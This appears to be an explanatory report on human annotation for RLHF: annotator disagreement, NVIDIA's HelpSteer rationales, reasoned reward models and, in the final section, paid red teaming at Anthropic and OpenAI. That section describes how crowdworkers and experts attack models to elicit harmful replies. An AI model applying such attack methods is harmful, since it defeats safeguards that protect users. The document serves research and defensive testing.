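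Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators did. This seems to favour the idea that disagreement came from mistakes, but differences in taste could produce the same result. If annotators make different mistakes, a model trained on thousands of their choices can average some of them out. If they differ in taste, as in the example above, a model that always chose the warm reply would agree with 75.5% of people, while two randomly chosen people would agree only 63% of the time.

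Asking the same person twice is more informative, because people with settled tastes would give the same answer each time, while people who make independent mistakes would sometimes contradict themselves. In the simplest version of the model, people making such mistakes would match their earlier choice only 63% of the time.

### Three roles for an annotator

Whether a company should worry about 63% agreement depends on what it wants from its annotators. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Annotators can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority because of whom they represent, so that their decision gives the company a reason to act even if it disagrees.

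The roles call for different working methods.

| Annotator's role | Whom to select | How to check the work | How to combine judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Gold labels and inter-annotator agreement | A single verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Inter-annotator agreement | A single verdict is usually enough |
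| Evidence about a community's views | A representative group, or people who know its views well | Avoid both gold labels and agreement | Keep the proportions on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Avoid both gold labels and agreement | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as a project that extended its designers' judgement and Anthropic's as one that gathered evidence. Bai and colleagues hoped that varied data and "the wisdom of the crowd" would be as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. If so, workers' low agreement with the researchers is less of a failure for Anthropic than it would have been for OpenAI, since the researchers might have been wrong.

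Neither company kept strictly to one role. OpenAI asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could recognise, which suggests it also wanted knowledge its researchers lacked. Anthropic's Slack discussions exposed annotators to the researchers' opinions, which made the annotators' evidence less independent, although Coyne accepts this may have been necessary. Anthropic's annotators were also not representative of the public, since they were a few dozen people chosen for their writing.

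Confusion about their role can cause annotators to disagree. An annotator deciding whether an answer is "harmless" might apply the company's policy, a personal standard or a guess about what most people think. Two annotators may then disagree because they are using different criteria. Coyne suspects that this explains some of the low agreement in RLHF research.

A company might also say that it relied on its annotators' independent judgement when it had chosen them for agreeing with its staff. If the model then causes harm, the annotators may appear partly to blame, even though the company made the important decisions.

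### Judging the same thing twice

In most RLHF datasets, few annotators judge the same reply more than once. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied two datasets that let them compare an annotator's judgements of identical or very similar material. Both datasets used scores from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted a difference of at least 15 points as inconsistent.

In PRISM, people rate models' replies. The researchers found 683 cases in which someone had rated two nearly identical exchanges. The scores were inconsistent in 136 of them (20%). In 44 of these cases, the prompt, the reply and the model were exactly the same. The average difference was 35 points. The researchers then looked for an explanation for each case.

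- In 25 cases, they thought the annotator had no real preference. One person gave an ordinary reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.
- In 14 cases, they thought the annotator had formed a preference on the spot. Someone gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could look balanced one day and evasive the next.
- In 4 cases, the annotator seemed confused or inattentive. One reply only repeated the user's words, yet someone gave it 47 on one occasion and 1 on another.
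- In the remaining case, the annotator seemed to have a real but unsettled opinion about whether a model should agree with a political statement.

These figures describe the 44 contradictions, not PRISM as a whole. The researchers also had to infer what the annotators were thinking from the exchange and the scores. Someone who scores a greeting 10 and later 100 may have no preference, or may have clicked carelessly or used the scale differently that day.

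In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful various prompts were. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues chose seven pairs of similar prompts. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, annotators' two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but gave 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

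It's hard to see a reason for that difference, but other cases are less clear. The researchers also treated two questions about reverse-engineering an app as equivalent. One asked how a security researcher would do it without exploiting the app, while the other came from someone studying penetration testing who asked for the steps. An annotator could reasonably think the first was safer.

In the other four pairs, the researchers thought one prompt was clearly more harmful. Annotators scored that prompt more than 15 points below the milder one in 8% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a description of children tormenting a stray cat and 6 to a more graphic version in which they abuse a cat over several days.

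This inconsistency affected the overall verdicts. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores about 13 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that random error would not skew the results in one direction like this.

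I would be wrong, however, to assume that random error on a scale with fixed ends always cancels out.

Someone who clicks at random will average about 50, which lowers the score of any prompt that careful annotators rate near 100. An annotator who gives almost everything a high score will look very consistent. The 18.6% figure therefore shows that the choice of annotators matters, but not which verdicts were right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

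Employers could not easily have screened these people out. Demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits explained little or none of the variation in consistency, and the contradictions persisted among annotators who passed attention checks.

Changing the form of the question can also change a person's answer. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) took 720 pairs of replies from Anthropic's data, half from the helpfulness set and half from the harmlessness set, and asked 33 computer science students to judge them in two ways. In one task, the students scored each reply on its own, from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both replies and chose the better one or neither. Two students judged each pair, and each student did both tasks on the same material at different times. The researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined.

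Two students choosing between the same replies agreed 59% of the time. A student's choices matched that student's own separate scores 60% of the time. After correcting for chance, students were somewhat more consistent with themselves (kappa 0.50) than with each other (0.40), but there was still a lot of inconsistency in both cases.

The most disputed pairs also differed between the two tasks, with an overlap of only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. If some pairs were disputed because their answers were too similar in quality, the same pairs should have been disputed both times. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the form of the task matters more than the individual pair.

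They also tried language models of no more than 8 billion parameters as annotators, and counted the reply that was less surprising under each model's predictions as its choice. The models usually agreed with one another more than the students did, but their choices matched the students' only moderately. High agreement between annotators can come from shared habits rather than correct judgement.

### When several answers are acceptable

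Most comparison tasks make the annotator choose one reply, even when both are acceptable. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *Hidden Consensus*. They showed 20 Malaysian participants questions about subjects such as religion, language and work, with three model-written answers to each. Participants marked each answer acceptable or unacceptable and could accept all three or none. Three people judged the answers to each of the 107 questions.

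The researchers chose Malaysia because people there may have different but reasonable grounds for their answers. For example, the country's independence can be dated to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or linked to 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A system that keeps only the most popular answer discards the other.

For 85 of the 107 questions (79%), at least two answers each won the approval of two or more of the three judges. Chua and colleagues call the extra answers "hidden consensus" and argue that choosing a single winner discards them.

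That percentage is less striking than it looks because participants accepted 65% of the answers they judged (625 of 963). If each person had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the questions would have had two or more answers approved by a majority. Requiring unanimous approval gives only slightly more support. By that count, 21.5% of the questions had two or more approved answers, compared with about 18% expected by chance.

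The study shows that people often find more than one answer acceptable. Participants approved at least two answers in 70% of their judgements. If they had been required to choose one, the data would have shown a preference each time, but not that they also found another answer acceptable. The study had too few participants, and too few judges per question (three), to show how Malaysian opinion is divided.

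### Averaging disagreement out or keeping it

The best argument for treating disagreement as noise is that the resulting models work. Anthropic's agreement rate was 63% and it used no sophisticated quality controls, yet its reward model chose the better answer in 86% of a separate set of test comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Another research group reported an average human score of 75% on the same test. Annotators also preferred the final model's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, although Bai and colleagues warned against assuming this would hold for real tasks.

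Many comparisons also have a clear answer. If one annotator prefers the advice to soak a wine-stained shirt in bleach and ammonia, which produce toxic gas when mixed, the employer should treat that as a mistake rather than a minority view. Statistical models can allow for careless annotators and difficult items, and averaging many single judgements costs less than asking people the same questions repeatedly.

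Some developers remove disputed items. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that dropping the 10–13% of items with the strongest disagreement raised agreement (kappa) from 0.48 to 0.70 for separate scores and from 0.43 to 0.72 for comparisons. But removing disagreements always makes annotators look more consistent, so the increase is not evidence that the discarded judgements were wrong. The discarded items may also include the ones on which people's values differ most.

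One reason to keep a record of disagreement is that a reward model's scores don't show it. If annotators split evenly between two replies, the ordinary training formula gives both replies the same score, whether ten people have no preference or two groups of five strongly object to opposite replies. If the split is uneven, reinforcement learning favours the majority's reply for everyone. Where people's values differ, a developer that wants to serve both groups needs to know the proportions and who belongs to each group.

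Keeping every disagreement would be a mistake too. There's little reason to keep three contradictory scores for "Hello" as evidence of human values. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude such judgements or give them less weight. They would still treat a preference as useful if someone expresses it fairly reliably, even if it sometimes changes. They suggest that employers repeat a small share of items to find out which kind of judgement they are collecting. Full checks would be expensive, and the researchers do not know how much checking is worth the cost.

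Coyne would sort the questions by type before collecting judgements. Whether a medication dose is correct has a factual answer, so disagreement usually means someone is wrong. Whether it is offensive to repeat words from a popular song depends on a community's standards, so the proportion of people holding each view matters. For political controversies, such as whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer, Coyne would let a representative group decide. The company could settle questions of style, such as whether its model sounds excited or neutral, by its own preferences.

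This would require several groups of annotators, with different instructions and checks, and more computing power. The developer would also have to decide how much each group's judgements should count when they conflict.

A choice without a reason does little to show an employer which kind of disagreement it has. Chua and colleagues asked participants to write a short reason for every rating. On a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three judges accepted a practical answer. Two also accepted an answer that weighed moral principle against career obligations, because it took both seriously and offered realistic options. Without the written reasons, the researchers could not have told those approvals from careless clicks.

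## Explaining the choice in writing: NVIDIA's HelpSteer annotators

A preference label records only which response the annotator chose. In the written rationale, the annotator names the better response, points to particular strengths and faults in both, and explains which of these determined the choice.

Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, a template for companies planning a project, tells annotators to rank responses on helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, in that order, and then explain the ranking in depth, including any trade-offs. In Mercor's example, response A is more accurate but could be somewhat harmful, while B is less accurate and less harmful. An annotator who ranks A first should state this trade-off. Otherwise, Mercor's customer couldn't tell whether the annotator had accepted the harm or missed it.

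The chip company NVIDIA, which also trains language models, has published the best-documented collections of human rationales, under the name HelpSteer.

### What NVIDIA asked for

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, released what they believed was the first open, general-purpose preference dataset with explanations written by people. Three to five annotators, working through Scale AI, judged each pair of responses independently. They first rated each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose a preference on a scale from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better), or marked both responses as invalid. The scale had no zero, because NVIDIA wanted annotators to look closely at small differences instead of declaring a tie.

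NVIDIA gave little guidance on how to write the explanation, and its own samples varied in quality. One concerned a request for a list of ways to increase oxygen, with items marked by lower-case letters. It criticized the losing response for using capitals and for getting the facts about respiration wrong. Another sample, about photosynthesis, cited only better "style and formatting" and some additional facts, without identifying those facts.

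The next collection, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), was larger and had stricter rules. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions compared responses. Scale AI supplied annotators for general, scientific and coding questions, and a second vendor, Translated, supplied those for 13 languages other than English. Annotators needed a relevant degree for scientific questions and experience as a software engineer for coding questions. They could search the web but not use language models.

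| | 2024 collection | 2025 collection |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 9,125 | 40,476 |
| Annotators per comparison | 3–5 | 3–5 |
| Required explanation | Free text | One or two sentences, 10–50 words |
| Average length of explanation | 483 characters | 215 characters |

In 2025, annotators had to state in the first sentence of each explanation which response was better and by how much. NVIDIA banned vague statements, lists, links and phrases such as "I think that". Annotators also wrote a separate comment of 50–250 words on each response, without mentioning the other one. NVIDIA used these longer comments to train models that revise answers.

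### A weak and a strong rationale

Suppose a landlord asks for a notice of at most 25 words. It should tell tenants that the water will be off on Tuesday from 9 to 11 a.m. and that they should store some beforehand. The annotator sees two responses, which are invented for this example.

| Response | Text | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dear residents, the water will be off on Thursday from 9 to 11 a.m. Please store some beforehand. Thank you for your patience! | 23 words |
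| 2 | The water will be off on Tuesday from 9 to 11 a.m. Please store enough water beforehand for drinking, cooking and flushing the toilet during those two hours. | 28 words |

A weak rationale might read: "Response 2 is better than Response 1. It is clearer, more accurate and more helpful to the user." It follows the rule about the opening sentence, but someone could have written it without reading either notice.

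A strong explanation might read: "Response 2 is better than Response 1 because Response 1 says Thursday instead of Tuesday, which would leave tenants without stored water. Response 2 is three words over the limit, but that is a smaller fault than the wrong day."

An ordinary reward model learns the same thing from both, because it receives only the label. The notices differ in their day, length, greeting and closing thanks, and a single label doesn't show which difference mattered. If similar pairs are common, the reward model may learn that longer notices are better, or that polite ones are worse.

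A generative reward model, which writes an assessment before giving its verdict, could learn more from the strong rationale because it contains two claims that can be checked against the notices and a judgement about which matters more. The weak rationale would teach the model to write praise that fits almost any winning response.

The strong rationale also gives an engineer something to search for, which the weak one doesn't. The engineer could look for other cases in which the model miscopied a date, and separately check how often it exceeds word limits.

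### Checking the annotator and settling disputes

When an employer uses rationales to check whether annotators have read the responses, a reviewer compares each rationale with the responses and accepts the label, returns it or removes the annotator. The reward model is trained on the accepted labels, and the rationales are not used in training.

Rationales can also expose a problem with the rating form. In the 2024 collection, 7.6% of explanations did not say that one response was better. Some said the two were equal, even though the annotator had been forced to choose. Without the explanation, the annotator's rating would have looked like a slight but real preference.

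Having to give reasons may make annotators more careful. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Alibaba, makes this claim, citing earlier work on HelpSteer, but does not test it. A test would need to compare similar annotators judging the same pairs, some of whom had to explain their choices and some of whom did not. A fluent rationale is also weaker evidence of careful reading now that a language model can write one, so NVIDIA's vendors took measures to prevent annotators from using such models.

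NVIDIA settled disputes between annotators using only their scores, although rationales could help with this too. For each pair, it kept the three scores that were closest together. If those three still differed by more than two points, it dropped the pair. For example, scores of −3, −1, 2 and 3 became −1, 2 and 3, which spanned four points, so the pair was dropped. Otherwise, the rounded average of the three scores became the overall preference. NVIDIA did not train its reward models on pairs whose average rounded to zero.

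NVIDIA measured agreement between annotators with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones. In 2024 the raw figure was 0.489. It rose to 0.843 after NVIDIA removed outlying scores and disputed pairs, and to 0.878 when it also excluded pairs whose scores averaged zero. The 2025 collection reached 0.890 after NVIDIA removed outliers in the same way.

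These filtered figures are almost no evidence of how carefully the annotators worked, because random scoring would produce similar agreement after filtering. If five annotators each picked one of the six scores at random, at least three would fall on the same side of zero, where scores are never more than two points apart, so NVIDIA would keep every pair. The three closest scores would then have a weighted kappa of about 0.89, the same as the 0.890 NVIDIA got after filtering. NVIDIA's annotators were not choosing at random, since that would have given a raw figure near zero instead of 0.489.

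The rule can also discard the score of the only annotator who was right. If four annotators like the friendly notice and overlook that it gives the wrong day, NVIDIA drops the score of the fifth, who caught the error. The NVIDIA team had read some of the early comments and thought outliers tended to be mistaken, which may well be true of most. But a reviewer who read the fifth annotator's rationale could check the notice and overrule the other four in a few seconds.

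Sometimes the annotators agree about the facts but disagree about how much each one matters. One might accept the wrong day as a slip the landlord would correct but treat the word limit as an explicit instruction. If both annotators have explained the trade-off, as Mercor asks, the employer can choose the label according to its own priorities. If those priorities later changed, it could correct the label without having anyone judge the pair again. The corrected label would enter training as usual, without the explanations that led to it.

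### Training a reward model on the explanations

In the 2024 project, NVIDIA tested whether the annotators' written explanations were useful for training. It trained three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to read a prompt and two responses and then produce an annotator's verdict. The first version learned to write the full explanation followed by the verdict. The second learned to write only the verdict statement, which often included a short reason. The third learned to write only the number of the better response.

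The researchers tested the models on RewardBench, a set of pairs of responses for which the better one is already known. The figures below are percentages of correct choices. Each "difficult chat" pair contains a good response and a very good one.

| What the model learned to write | Overall | Difficult chat | Mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation and verdict | 88.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 |
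| Verdict statement only | 88.4 | 78.7 | 85.3 |
| Number of the better response | 90.0 | 80.0 | 90.9 |

Overall, the model did best without any explanations. Wang and colleagues suggest that it could learn why one response was better more effectively on its own than from reasons people had written. The full explanations helped with difficult chat, the category closest to the annotators' own task, but the gain was small. The team also chose which trained versions to report by their scores on RewardBench itself, so a two-point gap in one category is weak evidence.

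Training on up to three explanations per pair instead of one raised the overall score from 86.1 to 88.1. The researchers warned that their results came from only about 6,600 pairs with free-form explanations, and that a larger or more structured dataset might lead to a different conclusion.

The strength of the preference, which many developers throw away, turned out to be more useful. NVIDIA multiplied the ordinary loss for each pair by the strength m, which was 1, 2 or 3:

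loss = −m × log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

A "much better" judgement counted three times as much in training as a "slightly better" one. This weighting raised a conventional reward model's score from 91.5 to 92.7 without using the annotators' written explanations.

In 2025 NVIDIA trained generative reward models by a different method, and again left the explanations out. The model wrote its own analysis of two responses, predicted how helpful people had found each one, and predicted their preference. The training reward was

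R = −(error in first helpfulness score + error in second helpfulness score + error in preference)

with a large extra penalty for using the wrong format. The model could write any analysis it liked, as long as the predicted numbers were close to the annotators' numbers. It learned to criticise responses without ever seeing a human criticism.

This worked well. When trained on the whole 2025 collection, the generative model chose correctly on 82.7% of RM-Bench, a harder test than RewardBench, compared with 78.5% for a conventional reward model. However, the two were built from different language models, and the generative one started from a model already trained to reason. When NVIDIA started from an ordinary Llama model instead, the generative model's score fell to 72.5%. A generative reward model also needs more than 100 times as much computing power for each judgement, which makes it expensive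 to use throughout RLHF.

### Rewarding the right reasons

A model trained only on verdicts can be right for bad reasons. With only two possible verdicts, even a poor analysis leads to the correct one about half the time, and training then reinforces the analysis along with the verdict.

Wang and colleagues at Alibaba looked for this problem in 19 language models. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 to split the HelpSteer3 explanations into separate reasons, then measured how many of those reasons each model also gave. In one case, a user wanted advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and its smaller relative o3-mini both chose the response that people had preferred. o3 explained that the other response broke the limit and left out the product's name. o3-mini cited the winner's emoji and its heading, which promised fewer than 100 characters, but didn't check whether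 the other response kept to the limit. It matched none of the annotator's four reasons. The best models in the study matched only about 40% of the human reasons on average.

The Alibaba researchers then used these lists of reasons for training. The process has four steps:

1. A language model turns the annotator's explanation into a list of specific reasons.
2. The reward model reads the same two responses, lists its own reasons in order of importance and gives a verdict.
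3. Another language model matches the two lists, and each reason can be used only once.
4. The reward model receives a score for its reasons, multiplied by 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong.

The score is higher when the matching reasons come early in the list. For every match, the researchers calculate the share of the model's reasons up to that point that were matches. They add these shares and divide by the number of human reasons. Suppose the strong rationale about the water notice yields two reasons, the wrong day and the excess words. If the reward model lists the wrong day first, extra practical detail second and the excess words third, it scores

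(1/1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83

If the model chooses the right notice only because that notice is more detailed, it scores zero. Training on the verdict alone would give both assessments full marks.

This method achieved 87.1% on RM-Bench and 82.0% on JudgeBench, another test of whether a model can identify the correct response. Training on verdicts alone gave results about 3 and 7 points lower, respectively. The model matched 37% of the human reasons, compared with 25% after verdict-only training. Using the new reward model for RLHF also produced better results, especially in creative writing.

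Few preference datasets contain explanations, so Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, tried to make a small number go further. They combined 12,000 HelpSteer3 comparisons that had human critiques with 48,000 comparisons that had only labels. A language model turned the critiques into checklists, which resemble the rubrics that some annotators write directly. A second model learned from these examples to produce a checklist for any pair, including pairs that no one had explained. A third compared the reward model's critique with the checklist and marked each point as correctly covered, missing or wrong. The critique's score was

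q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m is the number of points covered correctly, u the number missing and e the number the critique got wrong. A critique of the water notices that spots the wrong day but doesn't mention the word limit scores 2/(2 + 1) = 0.67. If it falsely claims that Response 2 keeps to the limit, it scores 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5.

Li and colleagues add a weighted version of q to the reward only when the verdict is correct. A correct verdict always earns at least 1, however poor the critique, so their scheme is more lenient than the Alibaba team's. If the model gets the verdict wrong on every attempt at a pair, they show it which points it missed, but not the answer, and let it try again. They report that both models they tried did better on all seven benchmarks than when trained on verdicts alone.

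The experiments from 2026 don't contradict NVIDIA's negative result from 2024. In 2024 the model had to imitate each explanation word for word, including its omissions. The later methods reward a model for finding the same faults, however it words them. They also used more data and started from newer models, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the change in method. In both cases another model rewrote the annotator's sentences as a list before they reached the reward model, which makes a specific rationale more valuable than an elegant one.

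This kind of training may not need human explanations. *Judging the Justification* (2026) describes a method that needs only people's verdicts and assesses whether a model's rationale is sound, covers the important points and supports the decision. That would save the cost of collecting explanations, but the standard for a good reason would come from the method's designers and their models instead of the people who made the choice.

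### Turning comments into revisions

In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the longer comments from 2025 more directly in training, to build a system in which one model answers a question, a second comments on the answer and a third revises it.

To build the commenting model, the researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B to imitate the annotators' comments on about 82,000 responses. For each response, they kept the three comments whose helpfulness ratings were closest, and they dropped the response if even those three ratings differed widely.

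To get training examples for the revising model, NVIDIA sent the comments to a separate group of annotators, who edited the responses and summarized their changes. A language model compared each summary with the comments, and the researchers removed any comment that the editor appeared to have ignored. The revising model then learned to produce the human edit from the question, the original response and the remaining comments.

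Some editors had followed their own opinions instead of the comments. NVIDIA had these tasks redone and used the original edits as bad examples when training the revising model. It also used unedited copies of responses as bad examples, because an early version of the model left about 30% of responses unchanged. After reinforcement learning with these examples, the model stopped copying responses.

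To test whether the comments mattered, the researchers trained another revising model on the same edits without the comments. The table compares the two models before reinforcement learning, using scores from AI judges.

| System | Easy questions (AlpacaEval) | Hard questions (Arena Hard) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no revision | 57.6 | 85.0 |
| Revision without comments | 67.4 | 84.5 |
| Revision with comments | 64.4 | 86.4 |

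The model revised its answers to easy questions better without comments, but comments helped on hard ones. This is plausible because a general tendency to improve answers is little help in fixing a specific error in a computer program. The advantage is uncertain, though, because the hard-question scores have margins of about ±1.5 points.

NVIDIA also had annotators compare the original model with a more elaborate version of the system that generated many comments and revisions. In 44 usable comparisons, they preferred the revised response 16 times and the original 7 times, and rated the two about equal in the other 21. In their explanations, they most often cited accuracy, coherence and conciseness as the reasons for the improvement.

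### Whether the stated reason is the real one

All these uses assume that a rationale at least partly reflects why the annotator chose a response. NVIDIA's 2024 analysis shows why this is hard to establish. It used a language model to classify the explanations. Only 5.9% mentioned stylistic qualities such as friendliness or persuasiveness, and 1.4% mentioned agreement with the user or a similar writing style, although earlier research had found that such qualities substantially influence people's choices. Wang and colleagues took the low figures as a sign that their guidelines had kept annotators focused on substance.

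A less flattering explanation is that the guidelines told annotators which criteria to use, so a conscientious annotator would explain the choice in those terms whatever the real reason for it. Few people would write that they preferred a response because it agreed with them, and many wouldn't realize that this was the reason.

The 2025 results give some reason to suspect that length influenced the annotators' rankings. NVIDIA's guidelines said that length should usually have no direct effect on the ranking, and that annotators should slightly prefer the shorter of two tied responses. Yet the reward model trained on the English comparisons chose a concise correct response over a concise wrong one 84.6% of the time, but over a longer wrong one only 59.8% of the time. For the model trained on the multilingual comparisons, accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%.

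The English-language annotators may have favoured long responses while giving other reasons. Or the longer responses may really have been more complete, and the reward model may have learned a crude shortcut from sound judgements. A better test would change one feature at a time. If annotators say they chose a notice because it had the right day, researchers could correct the day in the other notice to see whether the preference disappears. They could also add a friendly greeting, which nobody had mentioned, to see whether the preference changes.

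An explanation is further removed from the choice when a model writes it for someone else's label. In *GRAM-R²* (2025), a model learned from about 40,500 examples to explain existing preferences, then produced explanations for a million more. The model was given each label before it wrote the explanation, so it could justify a careless label as plausibly as a considered one.

A rationale can be useful even if it wasn't the real reason for the choice. Anyone can check that Response 1 gives the wrong day, whether or not that error put the annotator off. Claims about tone or general quality are much harder to verify, so a developer who uses them to learn what people value has to trust the annotator's explanation of why they chose as they did.

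## Trying to make a model fail: red teaming as paid work

Red teaming is the attempt to make a model fail. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) explain in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that the name comes from US military exercises in which some soldiers played the enemy, and red stood for the Soviet Union. Computer security specialists borrowed the term for staged attacks on their own systems, and AI developers later adopted it.

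### Anthropic's crowdworkers

In 2022, Anthropic published a detailed early account of this work, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues). For the study, 324 people in the United States made 38,961 attempts to get harmful replies from a chatbot. Anthropic recruited 307 of the participants through MTurk and the other 17 through Upwork.

Each annotator began by choosing a topic and writing a short description of their plan. Anthropic suggested a few topics but required none, and told people to stay within their own tolerance for upsetting subjects. It also asked them to be creative, keep to one topic and avoid obvious swearing.

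Each conversation usually lasted up to four turns. At each turn, the annotator picked the more harmful of two replies, and these choices supplied Bai and colleagues' harmlessness comparisons. Showing two replies gave the annotator twice as many chances to catch a bad one. At the end of the conversation, annotators rated their own success from 0 to 4. Five conversations made up one paid task.

MTurk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 per task and could finish at least two tasks an hour, so they could make at least $15 to $19 an hour, when California's minimum wage was $15. Upwork workers received $20 an hour. Anthropic estimated that it spent at least $60,000 on crowdworkers, or about $1.50 per attack, and that engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold.

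MTurk paid by the task, so some people tried to earn more by reusing one fill-in-the-blank request with different words. Anthropic learned little about the model from these requests. About 50 people made some 80% of the attacks, or roughly 600 each, so the collection mostly reflects what those people thought of trying. For example, the researchers found no attempts to obtain malicious code, although the models had learned some programming. Anthropic's own staff also found successful types of attack that were missing from the released data.

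### Which models resisted

Anthropic tested four kinds of model, each in three sizes. It assigned them at random to annotators, who did not know which kind they were talking to.

| Model | How it produced replies | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A general language model followed one example conversation | 5,152 |
| Prompted | The same model followed 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | 21,957 |
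| Best of 16 | The prompted model wrote 16 replies, and a reward model picked the two least harmful | 3,981 |
| RLHF | Reinforcement learning trained the prompted model to score well with the same reward model | 7,871 |

Annotators considered about 35% of their attacks successful. The prompted model was no harder to attack than the plain one. This surprised the researchers because the same 14 examples had made models less toxic in earlier tests that used a fixed list of prompts. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the list was less challenging than a person who could adjust the attack during the conversation.

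The best-of-16 models were the hardest to attack, although the researchers thought they often stayed harmless by being evasive. An evasive reply counted as safe in this experiment, even if the question was reasonable.

The evidence for RLHF is more mixed. Larger RLHF models appeared harder to attack than smaller ones when the reward model scored the conversations, but the annotators' ratings showed no clear trend with size. The reward model's scores are weaker evidence here because Anthropic had trained the RLHF models to raise those scores, as the researchers acknowledge.

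The most common subjects in a sample of 1,000 attacks were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and non-violent wrongdoing such as lying or cheating. Attacks about non-violent wrongdoing succeeded relatively often, perhaps because the harm was less obvious. Other attackers tried to get private information about people, and some of the addresses they received did not exist. An annotator could not have told an invented address from a serious leak without checking.

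### Disagreement about success

Anthropic had three Upwork workers rate each conversation in that sample on the same scale from 0 to 4, to find out whether other people would agree with the attackers. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance like Cohen's kappa but works for more than two people.

| Ratings compared | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Attacker and three reviewers, scores from 0 to 4 | 0.32 |
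| Attacker and three reviewers, success or failure only | 0.49 |
| Three reviewers, success or failure only | 0.55 |

Ganguli and colleagues called this poor to fair agreement. Some of the disagreement on the full scale was probably minor, because Fleiss's kappa gives a disagreement between 3 and 4 the same weight as one between 0 and 4. But people also often disagreed when the only question was whether the attack had worked.

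The reviewers agreed more with one another than with the attackers. The attackers knew what they were trying to achieve, so they may have counted a reply as a success when it looked harmless to someone else. They may also have judged their own attacks too generously. The study can't separate these explanations, but an attack success rate means little unless the developer also reports who judged the attacks.

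Some judgements required knowledge that Anthropic could not assume its workers had. If a model gives instructions for making a weapon, a person without technical training can tell that it should have refused, but not whether the instructions would work. The researchers suggested bringing in specialist organisations for such subjects.

### Recruiting experts

OpenAI has used outside experts to test major models since it released DALL-E 2, an image generator, in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company plans this work.

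To decide whom to recruit as testers, OpenAI staff first consider what harm a model might cause, who might suffer it and who might be responsible. For GPT-4, they prioritised natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For DALL-E 3, they were more concerned about misleading images and biased depictions of people. Scientists examined how well the o1 models could plan biology experiments and advise on laboratory safety. OpenAI also considers testers' languages, locations and backgrounds, since a chemist may not recognise a misleading claim about another country's election.

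The version of the model matters as well, because a tester can only find problems in the version they receive.

| Version given to testers | What it helps OpenAI learn | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Early model without safeguards | What the model can do and how risky it is before protection | Often hard to use, and unlike the public version |
| Early model with some safeguards | Whether it refuses dangerous requests | Still unlike the public version |
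| Model with safeguards around it as well | Whether filters and other protections work | May lack the monitoring that users face |
| Released product | How the whole system works in practice | The public already has access |

Testers looking for unknown risks usually get broad instructions and can explore as they choose. To check a known risk, OpenAI may specify the subject, the kind of attacker to imagine and the format for reporting results. The software also depends on the purpose of the test. A normal chat window shows what a user would see, direct access through code lets testers run many trials, and a labelling platform can display several answers side by side.

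Testers record the conversation, the type of problem, its severity and their reasons for that rating. These notes are the basis for a written report on the model's weaknesses. They also show OpenAI why an expert considered an answer dangerous when the danger isn't obvious to an engineer.

Besides taking experts' time, this kind of testing carries risks. Testers may gain an unfair advantage in their own research or business because they see a model early, and a successful attack can help criminals if the details spread. Ahmad and colleagues also expect testing to require more expertise as models improve, because fewer people will be able to judge whether an advanced answer is correct and dangerous.

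Experts and crowdworkers therefore suit different purposes. Anthropic needed tens of thousands of comparisons to train a reward model, and collecting that many from scientists would have been expensive. OpenAI's experts could recognise specialised risks that most crowdworkers would miss. Neither paper reports a trial in which both groups attacked the same model, so there is no direct measure of how much the extra expertise adds.

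### Turning a discovery into a repeatable test

An expert may find a problem that no existing rule covers. OpenAI first checks whether one of its policies applies, and if none does, decides whether to write a new policy or change how the model should behave. While testing GPT-4o's speech feature, red teamers found that the model sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice. The imitation could help someone commit fraud, and it was also the wrong voice for the product. OpenAI added protections and built a test that checks whether the model departs from its approved voices.

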